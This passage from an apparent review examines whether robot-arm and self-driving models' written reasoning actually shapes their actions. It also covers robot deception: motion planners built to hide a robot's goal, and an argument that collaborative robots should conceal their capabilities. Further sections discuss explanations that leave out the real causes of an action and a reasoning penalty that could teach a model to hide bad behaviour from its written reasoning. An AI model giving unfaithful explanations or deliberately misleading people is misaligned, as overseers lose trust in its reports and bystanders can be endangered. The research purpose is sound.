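Both changes did by far the most harm on tasks where the scene left the goal open, which are also the tasks where OpenVLA-OFT followed swapped instructions. Karnik and colleagues used a version of these tasks with altered lighting, textures and distracting objects. Their main evaluation combined all four task groups, which would have diluted any harm in the Goal group.

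Removing the text reduces success much less than corrupting it does. When Yin and colleagues replaced the text with blank placeholders, average success was 96.5 per cent, almost the same as the 96.8 per cent with normal text. With random text it fell to 85.1 per cent. They attribute this to the model using coherent text when there is some and otherwise relying on what it has learned about acting from images. With blank placeholders, the model also still had the correct instruction. These results fit the 91 per cent success in Karnik's test without text.

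But these explanations don't fully explain the disagreement. If Karnik's 100 episodes came about equally from the four groups, Trinh's results imply that misidentifying objects should have caused a loss of around 8 points. The interval in Karnik's table allows a loss of at most 5. The results for meaningless text are even further apart, with a loss of nearly 12 points in Yin's test and a gain of 4 in Karnik's. The kind of meaningless text may matter, since Trinh and colleagues also tried random text fragments and found them less harmful than swapped object names, even in the Goal group. Someone would need to run both sets of edits on the same episodes to settle this.

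Until then, an operator has some reason to take DeepThinkVLA's text seriously when it names an unexpected object, particularly on a table where the arm could do several things, but little reason to rely on it to predict when the gripper will open.

### How far the text moves the action

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, proposed a measure called *action faithfulness* that needs no false text. They interrupt the model after the first *i* steps of its reasoning, force it to produce an action straight away, and compare that action with the one it produces after all its reasoning:

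AF*ᵢ* = ‖*Aᵢ* − *A*‖₁

Here *Aᵢ* is the early action, *A* is the final one, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. If the arm would have moved 2 centimetres to the right after half the reasoning, but moves 3 centimetres after all of it, the score is 1 centimetre. A higher score means that the action depends more on the rest of the reasoning.

The measure takes little compute and can be used at every step, but it doesn't account for what the text means. In the example, the score would be the same if the rest of the reasoning had been about moving left. Gibberish that changed the action would also get a positive score. A high score therefore shows that the text influences the movement, but the movement may still not match what the text describes. A low score is also ambiguous, because the early reasoning may already contain everything the model needs.

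Duan and colleagues used the measure to check a way of speeding up a reasoning model that took about 5 seconds to produce each movement. Their faster version reuses old reasoning and generates the different parts in parallel, which cut the time to about 2.2 seconds and left the scores largely unchanged. An even faster version takes 0.7 seconds because the arm moves without waiting for new reasoning. Its scores were generally lower, and its text may describe a moment that has already passed.

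They also found that scores were notably low when they interrupted the model before it did any reasoning, which means the arm would have done much the same without the reasoning. They think this is because they built on a model that had originally learned to act without reasoning.

### Reasoning that helps most when the robot doesn't write it

Text that improves a robot's performance may still not be useful to someone watching the robot. Yin and colleagues trained a version of DeepThinkVLA without any stated reasoning, and it succeeded in 93.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 97.0 per cent for the full model. When they restricted how far the arm's joints could move, the full model succeeded in 72.6 per cent of tasks with its text and 68.8 per cent with the text blanked out. Foutter and colleagues call text that helps in this way functional reasoning, but the arm can still close its gripper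 when its text is about releasing.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compares models trained with different types of reasoning text, using 978,743 recordings of robot movements annotated for the study. On one difficult benchmark, a model with no reasoning succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time. Text about the next physical movement added 4.1 percentage points, and a list of positions for the gripper to pass through added 4.8. Text about the overall goal, the plan or the current subtask made results slightly worse when used alone. All the types together added 8.2 points.

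A bystander who wants a robot to explain itself would probably prefer "I'm clearing the table" to a string of coordinates, but the coordinates improved the arm's success more. Text that has more effect on the movement may also be easier to check, since "move left" can be compared with the next half second of motion, while "clear the table" is compatible with almost any movement. However, the study measured success and did not test whether the arm followed its movement-level text.

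It also found that generating the text before each action can make the robot less reliable, because an error early in the reasoning affects everything the model generates afterwards, including the action. When the researchers expanded the training data from one collection of recordings to four, models that generate text before acting got worse. Their own model, ERVLA, therefore learns from reasoning during training but normally acts without writing any. It succeeded in 86.9 per cent of tasks on the altered version of LIBERO, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version trained without reasoning.

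A robot built this way may be more capable, but it states no plan to compare with its movements. ERVLA can still generate reasoning if someone switches it on, but its training rewards it for acting well without that text. A company that wanted to show the reasoning to operators would first have to replace the reasoning with something else and see whether the arm moved differently.

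## Checking a self-driving model's stated reasons against its driving

Models that control robot arms mostly generate text about what they will do next. Driving models usually add a reason, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, and that reason can be false even when the car drives as the text described. Manalu and colleagues tested such reasons in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. In one experiment, they edited the model's text and checked whether its planned path changed. In the other, they edited the camera images to remove the object the model had given as its reason.

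### Separating meaning from wording

Each model first generates text, then computes a path using that text, the camera images and the car's recent motion. Manalu and colleagues edited the text, fed it back into the model with everything else unchanged, and had the model compute a new path. Three of their edits changed the decision stated in the text: one used a separate language model to rewrite it (turning "Nudge left" into "Nudge right", for example), one negated it with a template, and one replaced it with a sentence from another scene. Another edit deleted the text, and a fifth replaced it with meaningless filler.

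If the path moves after an edit, this doesn't prove that the model used the text's meaning, because these models can react to any change in wording. Suppose that changing "slow down" to "speed up" moves the path by 0.9 metres, but changing it to "reduce speed" moves it by 0.7. Only the remaining 0.2 metres can be credited to the meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

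Δ(*s*) = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

Here *s* is a scene, and *D* is the average distance between matching points on the paths that the model computes from the two texts. They calculated Δ for each scene and averaged the results. An average near zero means that the edit changed the path no more than rewording did. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

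| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Sentence from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
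| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

All figures are in metres. The DriveLM set has 799 scenes and the PhysicalAI-AV set has 349.

AutoVLA's and ORION's paths moved most when the text was missing or meaningless. Telling ORION to do something else moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar pattern in a driving simulator. They took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but a passenger could not work out how by reading it.

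Alpamayo 1.5 is the only one of the four that responded clearly to all three changes of decision, but deleting its text altered the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. Changing the decision in the text can evidently alter the car's path, but in ordinary driving the model would plan nearly the same path with no text at all. DeepThinkVLA, the robot arm model, was similar in that wrong text did more harm than blank text.

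Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled, partly because even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking its cameras. That is a demanding standard, since most people would want a car to depend more on its cameras than on one sentence. The rewritten decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average, roughly the width of a car. That could matter a great deal if the shift were sideways, but much less if the car stopped 2 metres further along an empty road. The measure doesn't distinguish between these cases, or show whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

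### Erasing the stated reason from the image

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image-editing tool to remove objects the models had named, along with their shadows and reflections. They removed 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The models then generated new text and a new path from the edited images.

The new texts never treated the erased object as still there, so they depend on the camera images, but any program that describes images would pass the same test. A change in the path would be a stronger sign that the object had caused the manoeuvre, but Manalu and colleagues give no figures for such changes. They inspected the paths and found that some did not match the new text.

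In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, the explanation was that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. At least one of these explanations must be wrong, since the same path can't be both a nudge right and a nudge left.

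They also checked the models' unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's text specified going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93 per cent). The figures were 71 of 155 scenes (46 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49 per cent) for Alpamayo R1, no better than chance.

The coin-toss result is probably less damning than it looks. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. When Foutter and colleagues have an AI model label their driving data, they warn it about this problem. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so many were presumably turns at junctions, where the side is obvious. That gap also makes it easier for AutoVLA to score well.

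AutoVLA's high score doesn't make its text a better explanation either. Its path usually matched the stated direction, but changing the decision had much less effect than deleting the text. The text and the path may match because both follow from the same images and driving instructions. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that ORION's speed matched its text in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation, even though scrambling the words made no difference.

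### Which objects matter to the car

A model can't state its reasons reliably if it can't tell which objects matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. In its opening example, a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crosswalk and another car is parked on the hard shoulder. The light is a cause of the car's behaviour, the pedestrian would become one by stepping into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant.

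They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best, a general-purpose model called Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for random guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored far below chance, at 36.9 per cent, perhaps partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

Models that answered well did not drive better. The correlation between the share of correct answers and the error in the predicted path was about −0.1. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's text influences its own path.

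The benchmark includes 1,000 reference paths for altered situations, such as the same junction with a red light. Alpamayo 1.5's path shifted appropriately in 16.8 per cent of these cases and hardly moved in 34 per cent. But Chembu and colleagues described the change only in words, so the camera images still showed a green light. A model that gives its camera images more weight than text will fail this test, even though passengers would often want it to favour the images.

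Finally, Chembu and colleagues replaced the stated reasoning in a single scene of a car accelerating through a green light. The five replacement texts called for caution, emergency braking, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path every time. The texts also had no effect on another driving model, OpenREAD, unless the researchers hid the camera images. They describe the reasoning as "functionally decorative", though they limit the claim to the tested models on this one scene.

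### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

These findings seem to conflict with those of Karnik and colleagues, whose corrections to Alpamayo 1.5's text made the car brake more and crash less on difficult clips. Nguyen and colleagues also tested this model, so four studies have changed its text, each in a different way.

| Study | New text | Did the car drive on? | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
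| Manalu and colleagues | A different decision | No, the model planned one path | Distance between paths | 0.48 to 0.64 m |
| Chembu and colleagues | Five invented reasons, in one scene | No | Whether the paths spread out | No effect |
| Karnik and colleagues | Corrections when the text seemed wrong | Yes | Collisions on 300 difficult clips | Fell from 15.3% to 10.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | An invented obstacle at every step | Yes | Distance travelled in 5.9 s | 20.1 m less |

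Much of the difference comes from whether the car keeps driving after the first plan. In an *open-loop* test, the model plans one path and the researchers measure it. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the path, and the model plans again from the car's new position. Nguyen and colleagues ran both tests with the same kind of text, describing a car that was not there. In the open-loop test, the text shortened the next two seconds of the planned path by only 0.39 metres. When they inserted the text at every step of a drive, the car was 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds, about a third of the length of the route. So an effect that looks weak in a single plan can be large after a few seconds of driving.

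In most of these studies, the new text also conflicted with the camera images. For example, Manalu and colleagues might tell the model to go when the images showed a reason to stop. Karnik's corrections were supposed to fit the scene, so the text and images should usually have supported the same action.

To measure how strongly camera images can counteract false text, Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the simulated road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car still always stopped for a stationary car, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The simulator's images look unlike the real streets on which Alpamayo learned to drive, which probably weakened the cameras' influence, so the researchers treat the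 sizes of their effects as upper limits.

The choice of outcome also matters. Stopping half a metre sooner adds half a metre to an average distance between paths, but it may also prevent a collision. So a modest average shift is compatible with 14 fewer collisions in 300 clips.

None of this explains why the single-scene test found no effect. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not respond to the text even when Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's recent motion, which left the text as its main source of information. The other three studies found that text moved this model's path. The replacement text may never have reached the separate decoder that computes the path, which reads stored results from when the model processed the text. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed these results after each replacement and checked their method by reinserting the original text, which changed nothing.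 Without evidence that Chembu and colleagues made a similar check, their one scene shouldn't outweigh three larger studies.

Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving, especially its speed. But the experiments mostly changed what the car was supposed to do, often along with the reason. "Slow down" might have the same effect whether it is followed by "for the pedestrian" or "for the speed bump". To test the reason separately, researchers could keep the decision and change only the object. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, recommends a related test, in which removing a critical object from the text should change the path predictably.

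### Five places where an explanation can break

If a model's stated reasoning is only loosely tied to its driving, a company might try to strengthen the connection through training. Foutter and colleagues first examined whether ordinary training already does this. They compared a version of Alpamayo trained only on examples with one that had also practised with rewards, using 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and which of them fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the one a human driver took.

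The version trained with rewards improved most reliably on sideways position in scenes where its text was also better. But it often planned better paths when its text hadn't improved, including some scenes where neither version's text matched the image and some where the older version's text was better. Accurate driving evidently doesn't require accurate text, though we can't tell from this comparison what caused the better paths.

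Foutter and colleagues then built a planner whose output has four parts: a description of the scene, a justification, a short decision such as "lane change left", and a path. In their example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The description should mention the tree and the empty lane beside it, the justification should explain why moving over is possible, the decision should be to change lanes, and the path should cross into the other lane. Five checks test whether these parts are consistent with each other. The table shows how often three versions of the planner passed each check on German roads, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

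| Check | Rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for expert-like reasons | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| The justification follows from the description | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| The decision follows from the justification | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| The path carries out the decision | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| The path matches the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
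| Whole output consistent | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Most failures occur at the first and last steps, where the text has to match the image or the path. The decision nearly always follows from the justification, perhaps because both are text. A company that checked only whether the written steps followed from one another would miss most of the failures.

### Why passing all five checks is not enough

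Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful planner must pass the checks, but that passing them doesn't make a planner faithful. They start from a strict definition. In a faithful planner, the image determines the description, the description determines the justification, and so on down to the path, with no other route from the image to the path. Let each *R* be 1 if a perfect judge finds that the later part fits the earlier one, and 0 if not. The overall consistency is

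*F* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅

A faithful planner generates each part from the one before it, so everything in a part must be traceable to earlier parts. *F* and every *R* are then 1, so a planner that fails any check is not faithful.

A planner can pass all five checks without using its text to compute its path, because it can still generate a text that fits the path. Its outputs could be identical to those of a faithful planner, so only an intervention test can distinguish the two.

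In the first half of the proof, Foutter and colleagues also assume that each part carries out the meaning of the one before. Without this assumption, a planner could go right whenever its text said "turn left", so the text would fully control the path but the path would contradict it. No practical car could meet the definition, because a decision to keep to the lane doesn't contain the shape of the road, and the planner has to use the image again to follow a bend.

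### Turning the checks into a reward

Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller AI model, Pinocchio, to perform the five checks. Gemini labelled 40,000 training outputs, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio's accuracy against withheld labels averaged 87 per cent and was lowest, at 78 per cent, for the check on whether the justification followed from the description.

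They then trained a planner on about 100,000 scenes with a reward that gave equal weight to accurate paths, consistency and correct formatting. Without the formatting part, it was

reward = −(distance from the human driver's path) + Σ log *c*

where *c* is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a pair of parts is consistent, and the sum covers the five checks. A pair that Pinocchio considers 90 per cent likely to be consistent costs the planner 0.11, and one that it considers 10 per cent likely costs 2.3, so obvious contradictions are expensive.

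The paper's headline gains in faithfulness, 4 and 18 per cent, are percentage-point differences from the last row of the table above. The planner trained with Pinocchio scored 4 points higher than the one rewarded for expert-like reasons and 18 points higher than the one rewarded only for accurate paths. On American roads the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Rewarding expert-like reasons therefore achieved most of the improvement over rewarding accurate paths alone, without Pinocchio. Pinocchio added a better match between text and path, while the planner rewarded for expert-like reasons was better at describing the image.

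These are gains in consistency, which the proof shows is not the same as faithfulness. Gemini also supplied the labels for Pinocchio and scored the finished planners. A planner that learned to produce the kind of text Gemini rates highly would score well whether or not its stated reasons matched its driving. The human annotators checked Gemini's judgement only on the data used to build Pinocchio, not on the outputs of the planners trained against it.

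The third headline result is that the planner was 1.6 times as responsive to altered scenes as Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires and oncoming vehicles, to 66 street scenes. A planner passed if its text identified the hazard, its path was a proper response and the text correctly linked the two. The planner trained with Pinocchio passed in five scenes (7.6 per cent) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

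The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The planner trained with Pinocchio produced a path that responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text did so in only 12, and the two were properly linked in five. In most of the scenes where the car reacted to the hazard, the text didn't correctly explain why, even though training rewarded text that fitted the path.

### Better driving explanations or better-looking text

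A reward for consistency can teach the planner to drive as its text describes, or to generate text that better describes the path it would have taken anyway. The second result would help a passenger who wants to know what the car will do, but it wouldn't make the stated reason any truer. For example, a car that slows at every crossing could pass every check while giving a pedestrian as its reason whenever one was there.

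Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training at Google. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave bad behaviour out of its reasoning text while still engaging in it, which would make the text a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

Google's penalty applied to the text, so a model could avoid it by writing something else. Pinocchio instead compares a driving planner's text with the image and the path, so the planner gains nothing by writing "slow down" and then speeding up. This makes it harder for the planner to conceal what the car does. But Pinocchio doesn't check why the planner chose a path, so it can't directly penalise a text that replaces the real cause with a plausible one.

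A consistency score can't distinguish these outcomes because it could rise in all of them. Manalu's two experiments could distinguish them if researchers erased some objects that the text doesn't name, as well as those it does.

| What the training changed | Changing the decision in the text | Erasing an object that the text left out |
|---|---|---|
| The car now follows its text | Moves the path more than before training | Seldom moves the path |
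| The text now describes the path better | Moves it no more than before | Seldom moves the path |
| The text now leaves out real causes | Moves it no more than before | Moves the path more often than before |

The first test needs the paraphrase control because training might also make a planner more sensitive to wording in general. The test should also record whether the path moved in the direction the new text described.

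Some evidence suggests that rewards can produce the first outcome. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's training included a reward for paths that matched its reasoning, while Manalu and colleagues report that Alpamayo R1 had no training with rewards. Inserting a sentence from another scene moved R1's path by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo 1.5's by 0.48 metres, and negating the decision moved them by 0.10 and 0.60 metres. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found effects three to five times weaker in R1. If the reward had only improved the text, the newer model should not respond so much more strongly to false text. However, other differences between the models may explain some of this gap. Manalu and colleagues say the models differ only in this last stage of training, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, the newer one also has a stronger language model and was trained on more data.

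When text steers the car, a mistake in the text can make the car hit someone, as it did in the trials with the pedestrian at the kerb. Chembu and colleagues also suggest that rewarding Alpamayo 1.5 for matching its text to its paths taught it to produce only explanations that suit ordinary driving. It scored 33.7 points lower on their causal questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model they treat as its starting point. OpenREAD, whose reward for correct answers did not depend on its path, lost only 2.3 points. This suggestion about the reward is a guess based on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of them with a different reward.

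Foutter's planners would allow a cleaner test, because they all started from the same model and differ mainly in their rewards. Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to use edits to the text as a training objective. Such edits are much easier to use as a test, and Manalu and colleagues have already run this test on more than a thousand scenes. If changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" shifted the path much further right for the planner trained with Pinocchio than for the one trained only for accuracy, the reward would have changed the driving as well as the text.

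## Preventing signals that mislead

A driving model can learn to state false reasons without anyone intending it, and some designers mislead people on purpose. A company that wants its robot's signals to be true has to look for both. The ethics literature distinguishes three kinds of robot deception, which *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024) defines by what the false impression is about.

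*External state deception* misrepresents or omits a fact about the outside world. A delivery robot would do this if it announced that the pavement ahead was closed when its operator only wanted people to clear the way. *Hidden state deception* conceals one of the robot's abilities or internal states, as when a cleaning robot films passers-by while appearing only to mop the floor. *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or state that the robot lacks, as when its head turns to follow a pedestrian its sensors haven't detected. A false turn signal is both hidden and superficial state deception, since it conceals the robot's actual intent and displays one it doesn't have.

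Researchers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that it doesn't, because a robot can give people false beliefs without anyone meaning it to. On their definition, the arm that reported too early that it had grasped the cream cheese deceived anyone who believed the text. The narrower definition, which covers only signals produced because they mislead, helps engineers separate faults from tricks. But a pedestrian who is misled into stepping in front of a robot is in equal danger whether the cause was a fault or a trick, so a company should look for every misleading signal before asking about intention.

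### What people thought of three deceptions

Rosero and colleagues recruited 507 people online, gave each one of three short stories, and kept 498 for the analysis after screening their answers. In one story, a care robot told an elderly woman that her dead husband was still alive. In another, a housekeeping robot in a holiday rental secretly recorded the guests. In the third, a robot in a home goods store said it was in pain while helping a colleague move something heavy. The colleague told it to stop, and another worker had to take its place.

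Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behaviour and how deceptive they found it. They also wrote how they would justify it. The last two columns show how many participants gave one of the common justifications and how many said the behaviour could not be justified.

| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Justified it | Called it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
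| False answer about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 98 | 10 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 38 | 58 |
| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 45 | 38 |

People approved of the false answer and disapproved of the feigned pain, though they found the two about equally deceptive. They seem to have judged the purpose as well as the deception. Of the 98 people who justified the false answer, 64 wrote about preventing harm and 34 about sparing Maria's feelings. Almost everyone who justified the feigned pain said that it helped the robot bond with its colleagues. Those who justified the recording suggested that it was for security or for checking the quality of the robot's work.

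The recording also led more participants to blame someone besides the robot. In that story, 111 participants said the property's owner or manager was being deceptive too, and only 32 blamed nobody else. In each of the other stories, about three-quarters of participants thought only the robot had deceived anyone.

These results don't show how the three kinds of deception rank in general, because each kind had only one story, and the stories also differed in setting, stakes and ending. Feigned pain might have scored better if it had only made Anita more careful and hadn't left someone else to do the robot's work. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using several scenarios for each kind.

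Written scenarios also tell the reader the truth, a limit that matters more for bystanders. Readers knew that the housekeeping robot was recording, but a real guest might never find out. The ratings therefore can't show how often people would notice a deception, what they would do while they believed it, or whether they would trust the next robot they met.

Rosero and colleagues cite test versions of iRobot's vacuum cleaners as a real case of hidden recording. The robots captured images of people at home, including children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images, and some leaked to social media groups. The company said the people in the images had accepted user agreements that allowed this. But a visitor to one of those homes might not have signed an agreement, and would have seen what looked like an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

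Experiments with deceptive robots have also had mixed results. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that deception had effects ranging from lower trust to better engagement and performance.

### Reversing the mathematics of legible motion

A planner that can make a robot's goal obvious can also hide it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, keep the observer model behind legible motion but have the planner minimise the probability of the real goal, *R*, over the whole movement:

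∫ P(*R* | path up to time *t*) d*t*

In the earlier example with two cups, moving 2 units to the right gave the right-hand cup a probability of 0.91. If the robot is going to the left-hand cup, the same movement gives its real goal only 0.09. With two possible goals, hiding one therefore means signalling the other. The planner can also aim to keep the two probabilities equal, which here means moving straight up between the cups, or to alternate between suggesting one cup and suggesting the other.

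Deceptive paths misled people watching videos of a moving dot and of a real robot arm. In one test with 313 people, exaggerating towards the wrong goal misled them more than staying ambiguous or switching between goals. But many people were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle, so a robot that gives no information about its goal can still leave people with a false belief.

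Viewers also found innocent explanations for the arm's odd movements. When it suddenly changed direction, one viewer thought it was adjusting its hand to get a better angle on the bottle. Such explanations make deception harder to detect, because people who explain away a false signal have no reason to report it.

Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot arm would take, then grab that bottle before the arm did. After two rounds of direct movement, the arm made a deceptive reach. Seven people thought it had misled them on purpose. Of the five who did not, three attributed the movement to how the arm worked. Ratings of the robot's skill as an opponent rose, and trust in it fell. Some participants said it had followed the rules, but that they trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

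In a final study, 51 people watched a dot move in six rounds. Paths that were always exaggerated towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round, but many fewer people by the sixth. Mixing deceptive and legible paths misled people more over the six rounds, because the truthful rounds gave them a reason to keep believing the movement. The truthful lights in the Leeds experiment had much the same effect.

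*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021) extended the game to 20 rounds with a simulated robot. The program became less likely to choose a strategy after using it, which kept people from learning the pattern. On seven-point scales, players rated the robot 6.1 for entertainment and 6.8 for intelligence, but 2.2 for trust.

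Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can calculate how deceptive a path is can use the same calculation to avoid deceiving people by accident. A company could run every planned path through the observer model and reject any that makes a wrong goal look most likely for more than, say, half a second. The functional reaches in the tea study, which seemed headed for the wrong cup until the very end, would have scored badly on this check. The check would have the same weaknesses as the model, so it would need to use the watcher's actual viewpoint and include the possibility that the robot is heading for none of the listed goals.

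### The argument for withholding information

*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) argues that a robot can do better by withholding information from someone it is helping, as well as from an opponent in a game. The paper models a task in which the person and the robot earn the same reward, but the person doesn't know the robot's *type*, such as whether it can reach distant blocks.

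The simplest example takes place on a line. A block at position 0 is worth 1 point, and a block at position 2 is worth 2. The team starts at 0.6 and has five moves. In each move, the person can shift the team by 0.2 in either direction, and the robot shifts it by 0.1. A "capable" robot can push either way, but a "confused" one can push only towards the nearer block. The person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable.

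If the person heads for the farther block throughout, the team reaches it only if the robot is capable, so the expected reward is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. Heading for the nearer block earns 1 point with either robot. The best policy is therefore for both types of robot to go to the nearer block, so the capable robot never shows that it could have gone farther. Sagheb and colleagues call such a robot *opaque*.

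This result depends on how fast the person learns. Someone who could recognise a capable robot from a single move could start towards the farther block and turn back if the robot proved to be confused. They would reach one of the blocks in time either way, for an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. In the example, the person's belief changes too slowly for this to work. In simulations too, opaque behaviour was more often optimal when interactions were short or people learned slowly.

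"Withholding" also understates what happens in the example. By the end, the robot's helpful partner is certain that it is confused. If the robot is capable, it has left that partner with a false belief about its abilities.

Sagheb and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people online, who shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time, and with another 13 people, who built towers with a real robot arm. The tower builders identified the arm's type 75 per cent of the time when it was transparent and 48 per cent when it was opaque, which was no better than guessing. Participants in both studies scored significantly higher with the opaque robots but did not clearly prefer either kind.

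The tower task's scoring helps explain this. The team gained half a point when the person and the arm chose the same kind of block, and lost half a point when they didn't. The opaque arm picked the same block whatever type of arm it was, which may have made its next choice easier to predict. So the experiment supports withholding information about a robot's capabilities, but not about its next action.

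The argument assumes a shared reward that both sides know, so it is a poor fit for bystanders. A company might still be tempted to apply it to them, because most encounters with a delivery robot are short and give people little time to learn. But a pedestrian and a delivery robot often compete for the same strip of pavement. If the robot's reward depends only on delivery time, its best policy may be to leave people unsure whether it will stop, so that they get out of its way.

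The remaining assumptions also fit strangers poorly. The person is assumed to know how common each type of robot is and to choose the best action given that knowledge, but a passer-by knows neither the types nor how common they are. People who made a mistake in the block task lost only points, whereas someone who wrongly believes that a robot can detect them may get hurt. The interaction is also longer than it looks, since a commuter may meet robots from the same fleet every day.

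Earlier work by Wagner and Arkin dealt with conflict instead of cooperation. According to Georgia Tech, their algorithms used deception only if the robot was in conflict with the other party and would benefit from deceiving it. They tested the algorithms on two robots playing hide-and-seek. A late delivery robot on a crowded pavement would meet both conditions, but that wouldn't make it acceptable for the robot to deceive pedestrians.

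### Playful deception

Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and whisking it away several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same. The arm held the cone at the end of a 55-centimetre rod, which was attached with magnets so that it would come off in a collision. The arm had five tricks, such as bouncing the cone from side to side or swinging it away in a large arc just before the person's hand reached it.

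Ninety-one people took part, but an equipment failure lost one person's data. Each participant received the cone once in a plain handover and once after a series of tricks, in random order, without warning that the robot might deceive them. The tricks lasted for a standard time, half that time or twice that time, depending on the participant's group.

The tricks raised people's ratings of pleasure, challenge and engagement, and made the robot seem slightly more competent. But people rated it as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe. The loss of perceived safety (an effect size of 0.50) was about as large as the gain in pleasure (0.45). On this measure, 0.14 counts as a large effect.

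The length of the teasing made no significant difference on any measure, though with about 30 people in each of the three groups, the study could have missed a modest effect. Whether people had managed to take the cone also made no significant difference to how safe they felt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people's sense of safety depended more on the deceptive behaviour than on the outcome. But the tricks also involved a long rod moving fast near people's hands, which might have felt unsafe without any deception. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing this robot with one that waves the rod just as fast but never pulls the cone away from someone reaching for it.

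The researchers suggest that such tricks could suit entertainment, hospitality and shops, but probably not healthcare, factories or transport. They tested only one teasing handover per person, in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the fun or the distrust would last longer. Someone who walks up to an ice cream stall has chosen to take part, unlike a passer-by whose path a robot blocks as a joke.

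### Acceptable pretence and feigned feelings

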